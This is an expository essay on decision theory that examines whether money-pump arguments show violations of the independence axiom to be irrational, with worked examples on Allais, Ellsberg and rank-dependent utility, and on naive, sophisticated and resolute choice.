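# Money pumps against violations of the independence axiom, and whether randomised policies or the caprice rule escape them

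## What is the independence axiom, and what is a money pump meant to show about it?

In philosophy and economics, expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent ranks options with uncertain outcomes. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average of those utilities weighted by the probability of each outcome. The theory rests on a few axioms about preference, and independence is among the most disputed. Roughly, it requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both gain the same chance of a third.

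Many people have preferences that violate this axiom and see nothing wrong with them. The axiom's defenders reply with a money-pump argument, which says that an agent with such preferences will, in some situation it fully understands, pay for something it could have kept for free. Critics have looked for ways such an agent could avoid this loss. It could choose a whole plan at the start, perhaps at random, and then keep to it. If it cannot compare some of its options, it could follow the caprice rule, which roughly forbids it to end up with something worse than an option it turned down.

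### Lotteries, preferences and gaps

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. ApC is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. An outcome includes everything the agent cares about, so a sum of money is a full outcome only if the agent cares about nothing else in that situation.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, starts from one relation, "at least as preferred as" (≿), and defines three others from it:

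- The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not.
- The agent is indifferent between A and B (A ∼ B) when both hold.
- The agent has a preferential gap between A and B (A ∥ B) when neither holds.

Indifference and a gap look the same in a single choice, because in both cases the agent lacks a strict preference and may pick arbitrarily. A small improvement to one option distinguishes them. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot receives an eleventh. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, in which case they have a gap. If the egg is A, the egg plus a dollar is a sweetening of it (A+), and the egg minus a dollar is a souring (A−).

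Gustafsson makes this insensitivity to small changes part of his definition of a gap, because otherwise the distinction between gaps and indifference would make no practical difference. An agent that maximises expected utility would be no easier to exploit if we merely relabelled all its indifferences as gaps.

### The four axioms

The usual axioms go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theory of utility in 1944. For all lotteries A, B and C:

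- Completeness: A ≿ B or B ≿ A, so there are no gaps.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then ApC ≻ BpC for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then the agent prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and prefers B to some other mixture of A and C.

A person violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar.

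The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when some utility function represents them, with the agent always preferring the lottery of higher expected utility. It is easy to see why such an agent obeys independence. The expected utility of a mixture is EU(ApC) = p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(C). Subtract the same expression for BpC, and the part that comes from C cancels:

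EU(ApC) − EU(BpC) = p·[EU(A) − EU(B)].

Since p is positive, the two differences have the same sign. Whatever C is, it cannot reverse the ranking.

Independence comes in several strengths, and an argument that works against violating one version can fail against violating another. Gustafsson distinguishes the three versions in the table. Each holds for all p strictly between 0 and 1, and preferences that violate one version also violate the versions below it.

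| Version of independence | Requirement | What it newly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Weak strict-preference | If A ≻ B, then not BpC ≻ ApC | A ≻ B with BpC ≻ ApC |
| Strong strict-preference | If A ≻ B, then ApC ≻ BpC | A ≻ B with ApC ∼ BpC or ApC ∥ BpC |
| Biconditional | A ≿ B if and only if ApC ≿ BpC | A ∼ B with a strict preference or a gap between the mixtures; A ∥ B with no gap between them |

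The weak version rules out only a reversal of preference. An agent that prefers A to B still satisfies it if they become indifferent when each option is mixed with the same chance of C. Expected utility theory needs more than this, so the list of four axioms includes the strong version.

### Two violations

Gustafsson's opening example of a violation of the independence axiom uses two choices. In the first, a person prefers $1M for sure to a 1/2 chance of $3M, because she does not want to risk getting nothing. In the second, she prefers a 1/3 chance of $3M to a 2/3 chance of $1M, because she risks getting nothing either way and $3M is the better prize.

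The second choice is the first with a 1/3 chance of nothing mixed into both options. Let A be the sure $1M, B the 1/2 chance of $3M, C nothing, and p = 2/3. Then ApC is a 2/3 chance of $1M, and BpC is a 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 chance of $3M. She has A ≻ B but BpC ≻ ApC, which violates even the weak version of the axiom. No assignment of utilities to the money fits both preferences. If nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1M) > ½u($3M). The second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), or equivalently ½u($3M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first.

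This pattern is a simplified relative of a more famous case, which the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in 1953. It has four lotteries, with prizes that depend on the same draw:

| Lottery | 1% | 10% | 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Yet L1 and L2 have the same entry in the last column, and so do L3 and L4. The two choices differ only in whether that shared 89% chance pays $1M or nothing.

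The Allais preferences break the biconditional version. By themselves they do not break either strict-preference version, as Gustafsson points out, because they do not specify how the person compares a sure $1M with a 10/11 chance of $5M, the two lotteries that remain when the 89% is removed. If she strictly prefers one of these to the other, one of her Allais preferences reverses that preference. The $1M/$3M pattern includes this comparison, so it is the cleaner test case.

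### Why such preferences can seem reasonable

Diminishing returns to money do not explain these choices. Someone who values the second million less than the first can still maximise expected utility, with a utility function that flattens as wealth grows. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes this point with a version of Allais's case in pounds, and concludes that wanting predictability for its own sake is not incoherent.

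The essay *On The Independence Axiom* gives a fuller defence. In the first Allais choice, the shared 89% is part of L1's guarantee of $1M, which anyone who chooses L2 gives up. In the second choice, there is no guarantee to lose. On this view, the shared part of the two lotteries affects how much risk it makes sense to take elsewhere, so an agent that looks at its total exposure should respond to it, even though independence requires the agent to ignore it.

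A preference for fairness can violate independence even when no money is involved. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* borrows an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben over giving it to Abbie, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. The coin toss is an even mixture of "Ben" and "Abbie", and giving Ben the treat outright is equivalent to an even mixture of "Ben" with itself. Since she prefers "Ben" to "Abbie", even the weak version of independence rules out her preference for the coin toss.

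A defender of expected utility can answer that these examples leave out relevant features of the outcomes. Someone who takes L2 and wins nothing has given up a certain million, and will feel worse than someone who takes L4 and wins nothing. If winning nothing is a different outcome in each case, the conflict with the theory may disappear. The same reply works for the mother, who cares whether the child got the treat by a fair procedure.

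Gustafsson objects that if outcomes could be divided without limit, redescription could explain away every alleged violation of every axiom. He proposes that two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This helps only as far as people agree on what rationality allows one to care about, and here they disagree. Redescription also fails to defend some of the people it is meant to defend. Suppose the winnings go to a charity and the chooser never learns the result. The outcome then includes no disappointment for the chooser, and anyone who still has the Allais preferences values the guaranteed minimum itself.

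### Decision trees, policies and backward induction

Money-pump arguments concern sequences of choices, whereas the case for and against independence has so far rested on intuitions about single choices. A decision tree represents a sequence of choices. The agent chooses which branch to take at a choice node, and a random event determines the branch at a chance node. A policy, or plan, specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent may reach, so each policy amounts to a lottery when viewed from the start of the tree.

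The $1M/$3M pattern can illustrate this. An agent first faces a chance node that leaves it with nothing with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets it choose between $1M for sure and a 1/2 chance of $3M. Evaluated from the start, the policy of taking the sure million gives a 2/3 chance of $1M, and the policy of gambling gives a 1/3 chance of $3M.

An agent using backward induction in such trees works out what it would choose at the last choice nodes, treats those choices as settled, and moves back one step at a time to the present. Gustafsson's version relies on decision-tree separability, the assumption that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

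The simplest money pumps target preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a coffee drinker can have one lump of sugar (A), two (B) or three (C). She cannot taste a one-lump difference, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she likes sweet coffee, so she prefers C to A.

In the traditional pump, she starts with A, and an exploiter offers to swap it for C, then C for B, and finally B for A− (A minus a small fee). If she considers each offer in isolation, she accepts all three and has paid for the cup she started with. This shows little, because a drinker who knows all the offers in advance can avoid the loss. She foresees that she would accept the last trade, so taking B would mean ending with A−. She prefers C to A−, so she stops at C and pays nothing.

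Foresight does not help her against a different order of offers, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. She holds A. The exploiter first offers A− for it. If she refuses, he offers B for it, and if she refuses again, he offers C. Accepting any offer ends the sequence. She knows all this, and the fee is small enough that she prefers A− to B. Working backwards:

1. At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers C to A.
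2. At the middle offer, refusing therefore means ending with C. She prefers B to C, so she would take B.
3. At the first offer, refusing therefore means ending with B. She prefers A− to B, so she takes A− and pays.

Refusing every offer would have left her with A without paying anything. One could object that an agent that had already chosen irrationally might have no reason to trust its later choices, and that backward induction tacitly assumes such trust. Gustafsson answers that the recommended choice here comes first and ends the sequence, so the argument does not need to assume trust at nodes that only an irrational choice could reach.

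### What a money-pump argument claims

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, separates two steps in the classic argument against cyclic preferences. The first is that the agent is open to exploitation, and the second is that the agent therefore cannot be rational. He notes that critics have disputed both. Some writers also make the separate prediction that sufficiently capable agents will have preferences that obey the axioms.

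To claim that a money pump exists is to claim that an agent would act in a certain way in a particular decision tree, which already depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses. These include backward induction, decision-tree separability, and the assumption that an agent who prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get it.

To conclude from this that the preferences are irrational, Gustafsson adds two principles. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. The second principle extends the argument to people who will never meet an exploiter. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck.

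The philosopher Brian Hedden resists this step by suggesting that a person's earlier and later selves may be like the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can both be rational and still both end up worse off than they might have been. Gustafsson replies that those players want different things, whereas the selves in a money pump share one set of preferences and should be able to coordinate. This reply seems weaker for violations of independence than for cycles. In the tree above, a person with the $1M/$3M pattern prefers the gamble before the first chance event, but prefers the sure million once she has got past it. Her earlier and later selves disagree about what to do at the same node, even though her preferences over lotteries have not changed.

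The prediction about capable agents is a separate kind of claim, found mostly in writing on AI safety, where authors have sometimes appealed to "coherence theorems" that supposedly prove it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not prove it, because it connects the four axioms with expected utility and does not deal with exploitation. Money-pump arguments do concern exploitation, but they are not theorems about what agents must be like. Their conclusions depend on substantive assumptions, such as separability, that an agent might not satisfy. The chance of meeting a money pump is irrelevant to Gustafsson's claim about rationality, but it matters a good deal to a forecast, since an agent that never faces such offers loses nothing by having preferences that would make it accept them.

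## How does the money pump against independence violations work?

A person with the $1M/$3M pattern prefers the gamble at the start, but she knows she will take the sure million if she gets past the first chance event. An exploiter can therefore sell her the gamble with the later choice removed. She has a reason to pay for this, even though she could have had the same gamble for free by turning down every offer.

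### The Independence Money Pump

Gustafsson calls the general form of this scheme the Independence Money Pump. It works against any agent with A ≻ B and BpC ≻ ApC, a reversal that even the weak version of independence forbids. Let E be an event with probability p. The agent holds BpC, so it will receive B if E occurs and C if E does not occur. It knows in advance what will happen:

1. The exploiter offers to swap BpC for B−pC−, which is the same lottery with a small fee taken from every outcome. If the agent accepts, there are no more offers, and it receives B− if E occurs and C− if not.
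2. If the agent declines, it waits to see whether E occurs. If E does not occur, it receives C.
3. If E does occur, the agent now holds B, and the exploiter offers to swap it for A at no charge.

The agent reasons backwards from the last choice, where it would take A because it prefers A to B. Declining the first offer would give it A if E occurs and C otherwise, which is ApC. So its effective choice at the start is between B−pC− and ApC. It prefers BpC to ApC, and if the fee is small enough it also prefers B−pC− to ApC, so it accepts the first offer and pays the fee.

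If the agent had declined both offers, it would have received B if E occurred and C otherwise. Having paid, it receives B− if E occurs and C− otherwise, so it is worse off by the fee either way. The exploiter never has to provide A, because the agent pays to avoid being offered it.

The argument assumes that a small enough fee exists. Gustafsson justifies this by arguing that an agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another must do so by some margin, and the fee can be smaller than that margin. As in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays at the first step, which ends the sequence, so the argument doesn't depend on how an agent would reason after an irrational choice.

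### The pump with numbers

To put numbers on this, we need a theory of choice that allows the $1M/$3M pattern. One is rank-dependent utility. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, credit John Quiggin and David Schmeidler with starting this family of models in the 1980s. An agent of this kind ranks the outcomes of a lottery from worst to best. It starts from the utility of the worst outcome and then adds each improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much:

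RDU = u(x₁) + w(P₂)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Here x₁ is the worst outcome, xₙ is the best, and Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The function w rises from 0 to 1. If w(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If w(p) is below p, the agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. This makes it cautious in a way that the utility function alone cannot represent.

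The following numbers were chosen to illustrate the pattern. Suppose w(p) = p/(2 − p), so that w(1/3) = 1/5, w(1/2) = 1/3 and w(2/3) = 1/2. Getting nothing has utility 0, $1M has utility 1 and $3M has utility 2.8. As before, C is getting nothing and p = 2/3. The fee lowers the utility of every outcome by 0.02.

| Lottery | What it gives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1M for sure | 1 |
| B | 1/2 chance of $3M | 1/3 × 2.8 = 0.933 |
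| ApC | 2/3 chance of $1M | 1/2 × 1 = 0.50 |
| BpC | 1/3 chance of $3M | 1/5 × 2.8 = 0.56 |
| B−pC− | 1/3 chance of $3M, less the fee in every case | 0.56 − 0.02 = 0.54 |

She prefers A to B and BpC to ApC, as the pump requires. She starts with BpC, worth 0.56. If she declines the first offer and E occurs, she will swap B for A, since A is worth 1 to her and B is worth 0.933. Declining is therefore worth 0.50 and paying is worth 0.54, so she pays. She would pay any fee worth less than 0.06.

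The next table shows what she receives under each of her three policies. A fair coin determines whether B pays off, so there are three equally likely states.

| Policy | E, B pays off | E, B does not pay off | Not E | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at the first offer | $3M less the fee | Nothing, less the fee | Nothing, less the fee | 0.54 |
| Decline, then keep B | $3M | Nothing | Nothing | 0.56 |
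| Decline, then take A | $1M | $1M | Nothing | 0.50 |

Paying is worse in every state than declining and then keeping B, but not worse in every state than declining and then taking A, which is what she would do if she declined. As she sees it at the start, she is paying 0.02 to avoid a loss of 0.06. The charge of irrationality therefore depends on comparing paying with declining and keeping B, the policy in the middle row. Critics of the pump dispute what follows from her failure to carry out that policy.

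Someone who maximises expected utility does not end up in this position. With the same utilities, she values B at 1.4 and would keep it at the last choice, so she can decline the first offer and have her 1/3 chance of $3M without paying. If she gave $3M a utility of only 1.8, she would prefer A to B, but she would also prefer ApC (0.67) to BpC (0.60), so she would decline the first offer and be glad of the swap. She does not want at the start to prevent her later choice in either case.

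### The same conflict without a fee

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, gives a shorter argument with no exploiter. The agent faces a chance event that gives it C with probability 1 − p and otherwise lets it choose between A and B, so it has two plans, one for each choice. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent never follows a plan when it prefers the prospect of another available plan, and he applies this at every point the agent can reach.

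An agent with A ≻ B and BpC ≻ ApC cannot satisfy this requirement. If it would take A, then before the chance event it is following the plan it likes less. If it would take B, it acts against its preference for A when the choice arrives. Gustafsson adds only the principle that preferences are irrational if they force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation.

The list of assumptions is short because the first is so strong. It requires the agent to act in line with its preferences at both times, but a violator's preferences at the two times favour different choices. A critic may say that a rational agent in this position has to act against one set of preferences or the other. The money pump replaces this requirement with a more widely accepted one, that an agent should not knowingly pay for what it could keep for free, but needs further assumptions about foresight and fees.

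### Why the Allais and Ellsberg preferences need another pump

In the Independence Money Pump, the agent must prefer A to B at the last choice. The Allais preferences do not guarantee this, because they do not determine how she compares a sure $1M with a 10/11 chance of $5M. If she has no strict preference between them, we cannot predict that she would make the last swap, and she has no clear reason to pay to avoid it.

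The same gap in the argument appears in another case. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not wish to follow the axioms that the statistician L. J. Savage had proposed for decisions without given probabilities. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if someone draws a ball of a winning colour. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times, they choose the bet whose chances they know.

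The two choices differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow. Yellow loses on both bets in the first choice and wins on both in the second. If people bet by the chance they assign to each colour, the first choice means they think red more likely than black, and the second means the opposite.

The Allais and Ellsberg preferences both have the form ApC ≻ BpC and BpD ≻ ApD, where the shared part changes from C to D. In Allais's case, C is $1M and D is nothing. In Ellsberg's case, p is the unknown chance that the ball is not yellow. This pattern violates what Gustafsson calls Independence for Constant Outcomes, which follows from the biconditional version of independence.

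His Constant-Outcomes Money Pump is easiest to follow with the four Allais lotteries. Suppose a person will get L3 (an 11% chance of $1M) if a fair coin lands heads, and L2 (a 10% chance of $5M and an 89% chance of $1M) if it lands tails. She prefers L4 to L3 and L1 to L2, so she is willing to pay a little to swap L3 for L4 if the coin lands heads, and L2 for L1 if it lands tails.

Before the toss, though, the package she starts with and the package she would trade it for offer the same chances:

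| Package | $5M | $1M | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3 on heads, L2 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| L4 on heads, L1 on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

The later trades would cost her money and leave her overall chances unchanged. The exploiter uses this as follows:

1. Before the toss, he offers to take one small fee and make no further offers.
2. If she declines and the coin lands heads, he offers L4 for L3 at the price of two such fees.
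3. If she declines and the coin lands tails, he offers L1 for L2, also at the price of two fees.

She foresees that she would accept the later offer whether the coin lands heads or tails. If she declines at the start, she will therefore end up with the same chances minus two fees, so she pays the single fee. This leaves her worse off in every state than if she had turned down every offer.

The same coin works for Ellsberg's urn. Suppose heads gives her the bet on "red or yellow" and tails gives her the bet on black. Exactly one side of the coin then wins for each colour of ball, so her chance of winning is 1/2 whatever the urn contains. After the trades she would have "black or yellow" on heads and red on tails, and her chance would again be 1/2. The unknown proportion affects her choices only after the toss, when she knows which bet she holds.

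This pump needs one principle that the Independence Money Pump does not. The principle applies when the outcomes of two gambles can be paired so that paired outcomes are equally likely and each outcome of one gamble is a soured version of its partner in the other. It requires the agent to prefer the gamble without the sourings. Risk aversion is no reason to reject this principle, because the soured gamble offers the same chances of slightly worse outcomes. Gustafsson points out that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the Allais preferences, accepts a stronger principle of the same kind.

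The decision theorist Howard Raiffa introduced the idea of combining the choices with a chance event in 1961 and used it again in a 1968 textbook. According to Gustafsson, Raiffa's cases were not yet money pumps, because the agent did not end up in every state with a soured version of what it would have had by refusing all offers. Gustafsson adds the fees and the first offer, which turn Raiffa's inconsistency into a certain loss.

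He concludes that the Allais and Ellsberg preferences are irrational and so are no objection to independence. This follows only if her choices after the toss depend solely on the lotteries still available to her. Someone who defends the Allais preferences on the grounds that total exposure to risk matters may say that L2 after a toss that could have brought L3 differs from L2 on its own. So the argument against these preferences relies on decision-tree separability as much as the argument against the $1M/$3M pattern does.

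### From a reversal to the stronger versions

Expected utility theory requires the strong version of independence, which also forbids strictly preferring A to B while being indifferent between ApC and BpC. An agent with these preferences would not pay to swap ApC for BpC, so an exploiter cannot use the Independence Money Pump without modification.

Gustafsson shows that the stronger axiom is needed by constructing a deliberately implausible theory. Outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and the value of a lottery is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling outcome, or zero if that difference is negative. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and the weak version of independence, but they do not maximise expected utility. Suppose A is good, B is neutral and C is cancelling. Then A has value 1 and B has value 0, so the agent prefers A to B.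 If each is mixed with an even chance of C, both mixtures have value 0, and the agent is indifferent between them.

To rule out such cases, Gustafsson derives a full reversal from the indifference. Suppose A ≻ B and ApC ∼ BpC.

1. The preference for A over B has some margin, so there is a soured A− with A ≻ A− ≻ B.
2. Replacing A with A− inside a lottery makes the lottery worse, so ApC ≻ A−pC.
3. The agent is indifferent between BpC and ApC, so by transitivity BpC ≻ A−pC.
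4. The agent now has A− ≻ B and BpC ≻ A−pC. This is the original pattern with A− in the place of A.

The exploiter can then run the Independence Money Pump, offering A− at the last choice. The second step uses a principle of stochastic dominance: if an agent prefers A to A−, it should also prefer any given chance of A to the same chance of A−, with the rest of the lottery unchanged. This principle resembles independence, but it applies only when one lottery is a soured version of the other. People with the Allais preferences can accept it, since their objection is to trading one kind of risk for another.

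The remaining violation of the biconditional version that does not involve a gap is A ∼ B with ApC ≻ BpC, and a similar derivation covers it. There is some soured mixture A−pC− that the agent still prefers to BpC. The agent prefers A to A−, so by transitivity it prefers B to A−. By stochastic dominance it prefers A−pC to A−pC−, so it also prefers A−pC to BpC. The preferences B ≻ A− and A−pC ≻ BpC form a full reversal with the roles exchanged.

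Neither derivation covers an agent that has A ≻ B and a gap between the mixtures. Gustafsson rules out that case by assuming completeness, so for agents with gaps the stronger axiom depends on a separate argument that gaps are irrational. In the 2020 paper he thought that money-pump arguments could not show that rationality requires completeness, but his later book offers a money pump for completeness.

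### What each argument assumes

In the later book, all of Gustafsson's arguments for the versions of independence share six assumptions:

- Backward induction, at least at nodes the agent can reach without an irrational choice.
- Decision-tree separability.
- A margin for every strict preference, so that a small enough fee always exists.
- Unexploitability: an agent that knows what decision problem it faces does not end up with a soured version of what it would have had by following the available plan of refusing every offer.
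- Preferential invulnerability: if some preferences force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in all.
- Possibility: the decision problem in question could arise.

The arguments differ in what they add to these.

| What the argument defends | Further assumptions |
|---|---|
| Weak version of independence | None |
| Independence for Constant Outcomes | Dominance between gambles with paired, equally likely outcomes |
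| Strong version of independence | Completeness, transitivity, stochastic dominance |
| Biconditional version of independence | Completeness, transitivity, stochastic dominance, and a preference for any lottery over its soured versions |

The pumps against violations of the weak version and of Independence for Constant Outcomes do not need completeness or transitivity. They work even if the agent has gaps elsewhere in its preferences, provided that it has the particular strict preferences they target. But these two principles are too weak to yield expected utility theory, even together with the other axioms. Gustafsson's implausible theory satisfies both.

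The argument depends heavily on what "available" means in the fourth assumption. The agent in the Independence Money Pump predicts that it will not follow the plan of refusing every offer. Gustafsson still counts the plan as available, because nothing outside the agent prevents it from making each choice in the plan. If a plan were available only when the agent could foresee carrying it out, the agent would not have paid for anything it could have kept without paying.

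### From book-making to theorems

According to Fishburn and Wakker, von Neumann and Morgenstern did not state the independence axiom in their theory of expected utility. They applied probabilities to classes of indifferent lotteries instead of single lotteries, which assumes that swapping one lottery for an equally good one inside a mixture makes no difference. Jacob Marschak and John Nash first published versions of the axiom in 1950.

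In the same year Savage persuaded the economist Paul Samuelson to accept the independence axiom, at first with a book-making argument, in which someone whose preferences violate the axiom accepts bets that together guarantee a loss. Samuelson was later more convinced by the argument that only one outcome of a lottery can occur, so the outcomes, unlike goods in a shopping basket, cannot make each other more or less valuable.

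In *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Green (1987) tried to determine when such an argument works. He noted that people often claimed that violators of independence can be led to make book against themselves, but that nobody seemed to have written the argument down. In his model, an outsider who knows the agent's preferences divides a lottery into stages and offers swaps between stages. The agent accepts anything it likes at least as much as what it holds, without considering later offers.

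Suppose the rank-dependent person from the worked example starts with ApC, worth 0.50. The outsider offers BpC for a fee worth 0.02, and she accepts because the result is worth 0.54. If E occurs, she holds B less the fee. He then offers A less the same fee, and she accepts again. Overall, she has exchanged ApC for ApC less the fee. A person with foresight would see where the first trade leads and refuse it. Gustafsson's pump avoids this problem by starting her with BpC and making the payment come first.

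Green proved that if an agent violates independence and the outsider can observe how the agent's initial lottery turns out, the outsider can lead the agent from some initial lottery to a loss. The outsider never has to pay anything and sometimes makes a profit. Green also proved that if the agent starts with a sure amount of money, the outsider can lead it to a clearly worse position only if its preferences are not quasi-convex, meaning that it prefers some mixture of two lotteries to both of those lotteries.

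The outsider can easily exploit someone who starts with a sure amount of money and prefers a mixture to both of its parts. He swaps her money for a mixture that she likes equally well. Once chance has selected one of the parts, she likes it less than her original amount, so she will exchange it for a smaller sure sum. The person in the worked example, by contrast, has a function w that curves upward. This makes her preferences quasi-convex, so Green's outsider cannot lead her from a sure sum to a plainly worse distribution of money. She can be exploited only when she already holds a suitable lottery. Green regarded his results as a strong argument for quasi-convexity but only qualified support for independence.

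Other writers derived independence without mentioning exploitation, including the economist Peter Hammond, who also put forward the argument that Gustafsson adapted into his pump. In a 1988 paper, Hammond required an agent to behave the same way in part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree. He also required the results it chooses to depend only on the results available, not on how the tree is arranged. He showed that an agent that meets these conditions in all possible trees has complete and transitive preferences that satisfy independence. If its behaviour also changes continuously with the probabilities, it maximises expected utility.

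Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*, stated the conflict in terms of three conditions:

- Reduction: the agent treats a lottery in several stages as the single lottery with the same overall probabilities.
- Consequentialism: how it evaluates one part of a tree does not depend on parts it can no longer reach, which is close to decision-tree separability.
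- Dynamic consistency: it later carries out the plan that it preferred at the start.

They showed that an agent can satisfy all three only if it maximises expected utility. The person in the worked example satisfies reduction because she values the two-stage version of BpC at 0.56, the same as any other 1/3 chance of $3M. She also satisfies consequentialism because she compares A and B without considering what might have happened. She must therefore be dynamically inconsistent, and the money pump exploits this to make her lose money.

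Sarin and Wakker's *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (1994) derived independence from weaker assumptions. Folding back means replacing each later part of a tree with the sure amount that the agent considers equally good, and then evaluating the earlier part. The agent can use any model of preference for this, provided it is complete, transitive and continuous and more money is always better. The only other requirement is that the order of successive chance events should not matter when there is no choice between them.

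Their example is an ice-cream vendor whose profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. If the tree begins with the weather, a vendor who folds back evaluates the profits on a warm day without regard to those on a cold day. If the tree begins with the crowd, he evaluates the profits from a big crowd without regard to those from a small one. Since both trees describe the same business, both kinds of separation must hold for the same preferences. A theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman then implies that every combination of weather and crowd is separable from the rest, which is independence for decisions without given probabilities.

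This derivation does not require known probabilities or any rule for multiplying them. But it does not fully establish expected utility, because how much the vendor values money could still depend on the weather and the crowd. Sarin and Wakker regard the remaining step as small.

These theorems show which conditions conflict with violating independence, and a violator can choose which to give up. *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal 1990) proposed giving up reduction, citing evidence that people do not always obey it. If the person in the worked example evaluated the two-stage version of BpC by folding back, she would value it at w(2/3) × 0.933 = 0.467 instead of 0.56. Declining and taking A would be worth 0.50, so she would refuse the exploiter's first offer and pay nothing. But she would value a 1/3 chance of $3M differently depending on whether one draw or two decided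 it. Sarin and Wakker object that the order and grouping of chance events often depend only on how an analyst chose to draw the tree.

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina instead gave up consequentialism. On their approach, the person's choice between A and B may depend on her earlier risk of getting nothing, even though she has survived it, so she can keep B as she planned. Sarin and Wakker note that this rules out ordinary folding back and makes large trees harder to analyse, because she can no longer evaluate each part on its own.

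## Can an agent avoid the pump by keeping to a plan?

The person in the worked example pays the fee because she predicts that she would later swap B for A. If she could rely on herself to keep B, she could decline the first offer and have her 1/3 chance of $3M without paying. The main dispute about the Independence Money Pump is whether it would be rational for her to keep B.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

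Decision theorists distinguish three ways of choosing in a tree:

- A naive chooser ranks the available plans and starts on the best one, without considering whether she will later depart from it.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices by backward induction and takes them into account now.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and follows it, even where she would choose otherwise had she not adopted it.

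The table below shows how they fare in the pump, with the same numbers as before. The last column gives the value she assigns at the start to the lottery she will actually face.

| Chooser | First offer | If E occurs | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines | Swaps B for A | 0.50 |
| Sophisticated | Pays the fee | Receives B less the fee | 0.54 |
| Resolute | Declines | Keeps B | 0.56 |

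The naive chooser pays nothing here, although she ends up with the lottery she likes least. But she would lose money to the trades from Green's model, even if she knew all the offers in advance. She does not predict her own choices, so if she started with ApC, she would buy BpC, planning to keep B, and then swap B for A once E had occurred.

The resolute chooser gets the full value of BpC. But if E occurs, she has to turn down a sure $1M, which she would take if she were choosing afresh, for a gamble that pays nothing half the time.

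### Do risks already borne still matter?

The case for swapping B for A assumes decision-tree separability. Machina (1989) and McClennen (*Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990) rejected this assumption for agents that violate independence.

Such an agent ranks whole lotteries, and how much she values one part depends on the rest. Requiring her to compare A and B on their own after E means asking her to evaluate one part separately, which she declined to do at the start. On the alternative view, the 1/3 risk of getting nothing is still part of the lottery she chose, so after E she should compare ApC with BpC, as she did before. Her ranking of the two has not changed, so she keeps B.

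This makes her choice depend on prizes she can no longer win. Suppose she would have received $1M, instead of nothing, if E had not occurred. With A, the whole gamble would then have guaranteed $1M, worth 1. With B, it would have given equal chances of nothing, $1M and $3M, worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/5 × 1.8 = 0.86. She would now swap B for A, although her options after E are the same as before. This looks arbitrary to someone who accepts separability, but someone who defends the Allais preferences would see the same pattern spread over time, because there is a guarantee to protect only when the prize without E is $1M.

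If the branch without E also contained a choice, her decision after E could even depend on what she would have chosen there. Wakker explores such cases in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, assuming resolute choice. He accepts that readers who dislike the resulting way of updating preferences may treat the paper as a negative result for resolute choice.

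On this view, the choice also depends on when the decision tree begins. A person who first hears of the choice between A and B after E has occurred has no plan to keep and would take A, while another person with the same preferences and remaining options keeps B because she made a plan earlier. A textbook problem specifies the first node, but in life a person has always faced earlier risks, so a defender of this view has to explain which of them still affect what she should choose.

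Buchak is less committed to resoluteness. In her theory of risk-weighted expected utility, she uses the rank-dependent formula as an account of rational choice, whereas Quiggin and others offered such formulas mainly to describe behaviour. She has argued that both sophisticated and resolute choice can justify how agents who follow her theory choose over time. On that view, an agent facing the pump could defensibly either pay the fee or decline and keep B. R. A. Briggs disputes that these agents are rational over time.

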